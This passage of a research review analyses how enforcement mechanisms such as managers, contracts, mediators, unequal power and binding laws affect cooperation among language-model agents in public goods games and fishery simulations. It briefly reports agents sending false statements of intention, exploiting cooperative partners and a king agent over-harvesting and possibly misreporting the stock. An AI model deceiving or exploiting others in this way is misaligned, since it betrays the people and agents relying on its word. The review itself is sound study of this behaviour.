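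The manager's powers are enough to change a worker's incentives. A worker that contributes nothing keeps 20 tokens and loses 6.4 from its share of the pool, for a net gain of 13.6. The manager can spend 5 tokens to take 15 from that worker, which more than cancels the gain. The budget covers two such punishments per round, so the manager can't fully punish all four workers at once.

Punishing a worker costs the manager part of its own earnings. If the worker then contributes all 20 tokens in the next round, the manager's share of the pool rises by 6.4 tokens, more than the 5 it spent. A selfish manager therefore has a reason to punish if it expects the worker to respond this way.

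Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok 3's cooperation rate rose from 16% without a manager to 100% with one. Qwen Plus rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on whether the manager was permanent, elected every five rounds or replaced every round. They conclude that enforcement "rescues defectors". But the groups without a manager in this comparison were silent, and the groups with one could send public and private messages. Their channel experiment supplies the missing comparison:

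| Model | Silent, no manager | Talking, no manager | Talking, with manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 16% (4.5% in a second batch) | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 62% | 56% to 76% |

Messages alone brought Grok to 95%, so the manager can account for at most the last 5 points. For Qwen, adding a manager changed the result by anywhere from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 14. A manager also did not consistently make Qwen more truthful. Between 13% and 33% of its messages that stated an intention were false under a manager, compared with 20.3% when its agents had the same channels without one.

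The cooperation rate doesn't measure how much an agent gives, so it may miss part of the manager's effect. In another experiment, which also reports contributions, Seyedin and colleagues put one agent in permanent charge of four workers running on a different model. Qwen workers contributed 18.4 tokens on average under a Claude Sonnet 4.5 manager, 19.0 under Grok and 13.4 under GPT-4o. Groups of five Qwen agents that could talk but had no manager contributed only 5.7.

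This suggests that a manager's authority helped Qwen more than the cooperation rates show. But the manager from another model was also a new and more generous partner, and Seyedin and colleagues did not test the same groups with this partner but without its powers.

A matching comparison with four Claude agents and one Qwen agent gave the opposite result. The Claude workers contributed 10.0 tokens each when Qwen was the manager, while the five agents contributed 19.5 on average when there was no manager. Each figure comes from only two trials, but the gap is large. Putting the least cooperative agent in charge seems to have roughly halved what the others gave, even though the same agent had no such effect as an ordinary member.

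It is unclear how much the managers punished workers. For all six pairings of a manager with workers from another model, the published table lists zero punishments and zero rewards. If that is right, the possibility of punishment alone changed the workers' behavior. But the same table lists group earnings of 1,520 tokens for the Grok workers under Claude. Five agents who contributed fully for 20 rounds would gain only 1,200 tokens beyond what they were given, so rewards probably supplied the rest and the zeros may be wrong.

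### One defector or two

Groups of five different models provide this study's best evidence that enforcement adds to the effect of communication. Seyedin and colleagues formed six of these groups, leaving out a different model each time, and ran them with and without an elected manager. Agents could send public and private messages in both versions.

| Model left out | Cooperation without a manager | Drop compared with an elected manager | Average contribution without a manager |
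|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 99.5% | 0.5 points | 18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 86.5% | 12.5 points | 12.9 |
| Grok 3 | 85.5% | 13.5 points | 17.1 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 15.0 points | 16.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 19.5 points | 12.9 |

All six groups cooperated in 99% to 100% of decisions when they had a manager, and every group that included Qwen did noticeably worse without one. The manager helped more here than in groups of identical Grok agents, where talking had already brought cooperation close to its maximum.

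Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group without enforcement can restrain one defector but not two. They classify Grok and Qwen as defectors because of their behavior in silent groups. When both were present, their contributions drifted toward zero by round 20. In a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent, Qwen kept contributing almost everything until the end.

But the group without Grok also had only one defector, Qwen, and it cooperated less than two of the four groups that contained both Grok and Qwen. The other four agents could contribute at most 80 tokens in total, so the average of 17.1 implies that Qwen gave at least 5.5 tokens per round. If the others gave everything, Qwen behaved much as it did among copies of itself. Four Claude agents could contain Qwen, while one Claude agent with GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek apparently could not. Who the partners are may therefore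 matter more than the number of defectors.

With two trials per group, differences of a few points between these groups mean little. The manager can give rewards as well as punishments, and elections add campaign speeches and private offers, so these results show the effect of the whole arrangement rather than of punishment alone.

### How four mechanisms change the incentives

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several forms of enforcement across four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. They told every agent to maximize its own points.

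In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gains one point by defecting, whatever the other does. Each mechanism gives the players a way to cooperate despite this incentive.

Repeating the game lets a player respond to its partner's earlier moves. Another round follows with probability 0.8, so a game lasts five rounds on average. If both players cooperate until someone defects and defect from then on, continued cooperation yields an expected 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points. Defecting at once yields an expected 7 points, 3 now and 4 later. Cooperating yields at least as much as defecting whenever the probability of another round is at least one half.

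In the reputation mechanism, each agent gets a new partner every round and can see what that partner did recently. A defector may therefore lose points when later partners refuse to cooperate with it. Tewolde and colleagues tested a simple version that shows the partner's own history and a fuller one that also shows the histories of the partner's earlier partners.

A mediator is a program that plays for any agent that delegates its decision. If the mediator cooperates when both players delegate and defects when only one does, delegating is never worse for an agent than playing for itself. An agent whose partner delegates gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself. If the partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for the agent, which is the best move the agent could have made itself.

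Contracts move points between the players. Suppose both accept a contract under which a defector gives the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating yields 2. Cooperating against a defector yields 0 + 2 = 2 points, compared with 1 if both defect and the transfers cancel out. Any transfer above 1 point makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does.

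The agents design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposes one, and then all agents vote for every proposal they approve of. The proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. Before playing, each agent decides whether to delegate to the winning mediator or accept the winning contract. In most games, at least one proposal had every participant's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

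One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, including weaker models whose own proposals were unworkable. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as any alternative. The trust game was harder, and most models achieved this in only 50% to 67% of their proposals.

### How much each mechanism achieved

Tewolde and colleagues matched six models against each other in every combination. They rescaled the payoffs to be 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The table shows averages across the four games.

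| Mechanism | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Reputation, simple | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
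| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

The column for all models shows how well the population did. The other columns show what each model earned, not how often it cooperated. GPT-4o scored below zero without a mechanism because it still cooperated about half the time in most games and the newer models exploited it. Gemini scored above 1 with contracts because it could collect payments from other players.

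Contracts and mediators worked best, which fits the theory, since an agent that has accepted a good contract no longer has to trust anyone. Reputation, like repetition, can in theory sustain cooperation, but surprisingly, the agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. Giving them more information about past partners made the results worse.

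Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common. Payoffs rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediators and contracts, but fell to 0.02 without any mechanism. When Willis and colleagues let users of a commons without communication copy the highest earners, restraint collapsed in groups of 64. Some kinds of enforcement can reverse this pressure against restraint by making cooperation more profitable.

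*CoopEval* does not include cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages, among its mechanisms. In an appendix, Tewolde and colleagues argue that it cannot resolve a social dilemma because defecting remains the dominant action whatever the players say. They did not test this claim. It is correct for selfish players who meet once, but language models do not always behave like such players. In the game used by Seyedin and colleagues, holding tokens back is also the dominant choice in each round, yet public messages raised the contributions of Grok's agents from almost nothing to almost everything they had.

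Communication can also be useful when enforcement is available. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation, but they note that universal defection remains an equilibrium too. Agents that expect everyone else to reject a contract gain nothing by accepting it. The proposals and votes may have helped agents overcome this problem by showing which arrangement the others favored. Agents could send similar signals by voting on a nonbinding proposal, but *CoopEval* has no such control.

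### When punishment is optional

A manager or an automatic contract settles who will enforce the rules. If ordinary members have to give up some of their own payoff to punish each other, they face a second dilemma, because each would rather someone else did the punishing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, free-ride more than other models in public goods games with optional punishment. The option to punish therefore does not by itself make a capable model cooperate.

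The gap between reasoning models and others may have narrowed since then. Tewolde and colleagues found that in one-shot games without a mechanism, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned off and Qwen3-30B defected about as consistently as the reasoning models. Yet Gemini did well with mediators and contracts, with or without reasoning, so a model that free-rides when nothing prevents it may cooperate readily when cooperation brings a higher payoff.

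Messages can even increase the losses from optional punishment. This apparently happened in Madmoun and Lahlou's public goods game, where messages raised contributions but lowered payoffs at the smaller multiplier.

### A boss or a king over the commons

Authority can also protect the agent that takes too much. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) introduces SovSim, a variant of GovSim in which one of four agents has more power than the others. The pool starts at its limit of $120 and regrows as GovSim's lake does, so the group can sustainably take $60 per round from a full pool, or $15 each.

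An agent earns $1 for each $3 it takes. Each agent also receives a quarter of what remains after the harvest, so taking $3 costs every agent, including the taker, $0.75. The taker gains a net $0.25, and the group as a whole loses $2. Borah tested eleven models and gives detailed results for six, with five runs of up to 12 rounds for each. The totals in this table combine those six.

| Version | Power of the fourth agent | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Average survival (rounds) |
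|---|---|---|---|
| Equal citizens | none | 27 of 30 | 11.5 |
| Boss | sees what the others took, then takes up to $30 | 14 of 30 | 8.2 |
| King | sees what the others took, then takes any amount | 7 of 30 | 4.5 |
| King who reports the stock | also tells the others how much is in the pool, truthfully or not | 4 of 30 | 3.8 |

The boss has the same $30 limit as the workers, so letting it move last and see their harvests was enough to halve the number of successful runs. GPT-4o-mini groups went from always surviving to never surviving. GPT-5 always preserved the pool under a boss but never under a king.

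GPT-4o's groups survived every run under an ordinary king. In the successful GPT-4o and o3 runs that Borah plots, the king took little until the last round, then took a large share. The resource's survival for 12 rounds may therefore depend on the king expecting more rounds to come.

In Borah's study, the king can take fish that the peasants have saved, but it has no special power to punish them and they can't punish it, so the study doesn't measure enforcement of an agreement. Borah describes harvest decisions in each round but no group discussion, so the study also doesn't show whether talking would have restrained the king.

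The only message is the king's report of the stock, which the peasants cannot check. Successful runs fell from seven to four when the report was added, but the difference is too small to establish that the report did harm. When the agents were equal citizens, five of the six models preserved the pool in every run, which supports the earlier finding that groups can manage without messages when the task is easy enough.

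### Laws that the environment carries out

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests binding rules more directly, in a renewable fishery. Five agents harvest fish, talk and may then propose laws, written as short programs. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move fish between agents' accounts and a shared treasury, or expel a member. The software tests each law on a copy of the game and returns faulty ones for repair. If a majority approves a valid law, the software applies it in every later round.

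Rehm compared these groups with others that played the same game and had the same opportunity for discussion but could not make laws. He ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each in three versions of the fishery.

These agents, unlike those in the original GovSim, need 7 fish per round to survive. An agent that falls short uses its savings and drops out permanently when they are gone. The original lake can sustainably supply 50 fish per round, well above the 35 that five agents need. In the second version, the lake shrinks until the total supply over the game only just covers their needs. In the third, the sustainable catch falls to 28 fish per round, enough for only four agents.

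| Fishery | Nobody starved and the run lasted 12 rounds: talk only | Talk and binding laws | At least one agent left after 12 rounds: talk only | Talk and binding laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 21 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Just enough | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| Too little for five | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

Even when fish were plentiful, 11 of the 40 groups that could only talk lost all their agents before the end. Discussion alone therefore still did not guarantee survival, although the models were much newer than those in the original GovSim.

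In the plentiful fishery, nine more groups avoided starvation with binding laws than without them. The p-value is 0.035, but it rises to 0.211 after correction for Rehm's six comparisons, so the benefit is plausible but not well established. The average overshoot score, which measures overfishing, hardly changed (20.8 without laws and 19.8 with them). The laws may have helped partly by moving fish to agents that would otherwise have starved.

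In the harshest fishery, laws made almost no difference. Expelling one agent early would have reduced demand to the sustainable catch, and agents did propose expulsions. Across the three fisheries, laws whose preview named an agent to be expelled made up 16.9% of proposals, but the groups passed only 1.6% of them, compared with 35.4% of catch limits.

Whether a group adopts an enforceable rule can depend on how a message presents it. Rehm took one law from a finished run and asked models to vote on different versions of it. When the preview named an agent that would be expelled at once, 8% voted in favor. When the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis, so that the preview showed no victim, 55% voted in favor. A gap remained even when voters saw the full program, although most of them described the expulsion in their own words.

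When Rehm let one agent enact laws without a vote, every expulsion law took effect, but only 6 of 40 groups avoided starvation, so voting was not the only obstacle. Turning on extended reasoning raised the number that avoided it to 11, all by expelling members. Starting the treasury with 100 fish also raised the number to 11, and ten of those groups kept all five members. The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the fish, but they no longer had to choose a member to expel.

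### Which comparisons isolate enforcement

| Comparison | Talk | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrom and colleagues, people | tested alone and with punishment | tested alone and with talk |
| Seyedin and colleagues, silent groups and groups with a manager | changes | changes |
| Seyedin and colleagues, talking groups with and without a manager | allowed in both | changes, together with rewards and, in mixed groups, elections |
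| Tewolde and colleagues | no open discussion, but mediators and contracts come with proposals and votes | changes |
| Borah | no discussion described, apart from one king's report | unequal power, with no enforcement of agreements |
| Rehm | discussion in both | changes, together with drafting, testing and voting |

Grok's jump from 16% to 100% is in the second row, so it cannot be attributed to punishment. Seyedin and colleagues ran three of the four groups needed for a full comparison but did not test a manager in charge of silent workers. Their results therefore cannot show whether the threat of punishment works alone or needs messages that explain what the manager expects.

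Rehm's comparison is the closest to GovSim's original question, but the groups with laws also had more chances to think about the fishery. An agent has to choose a number to write a law, and it sees some of the consequences in the trial run. A further experiment could add a third set of groups that draft, test and vote on laws that the software then ignores. If these groups did as well as those with binding laws, the benefit would come from settling on a precise rule, and enforcement would have added nothing.
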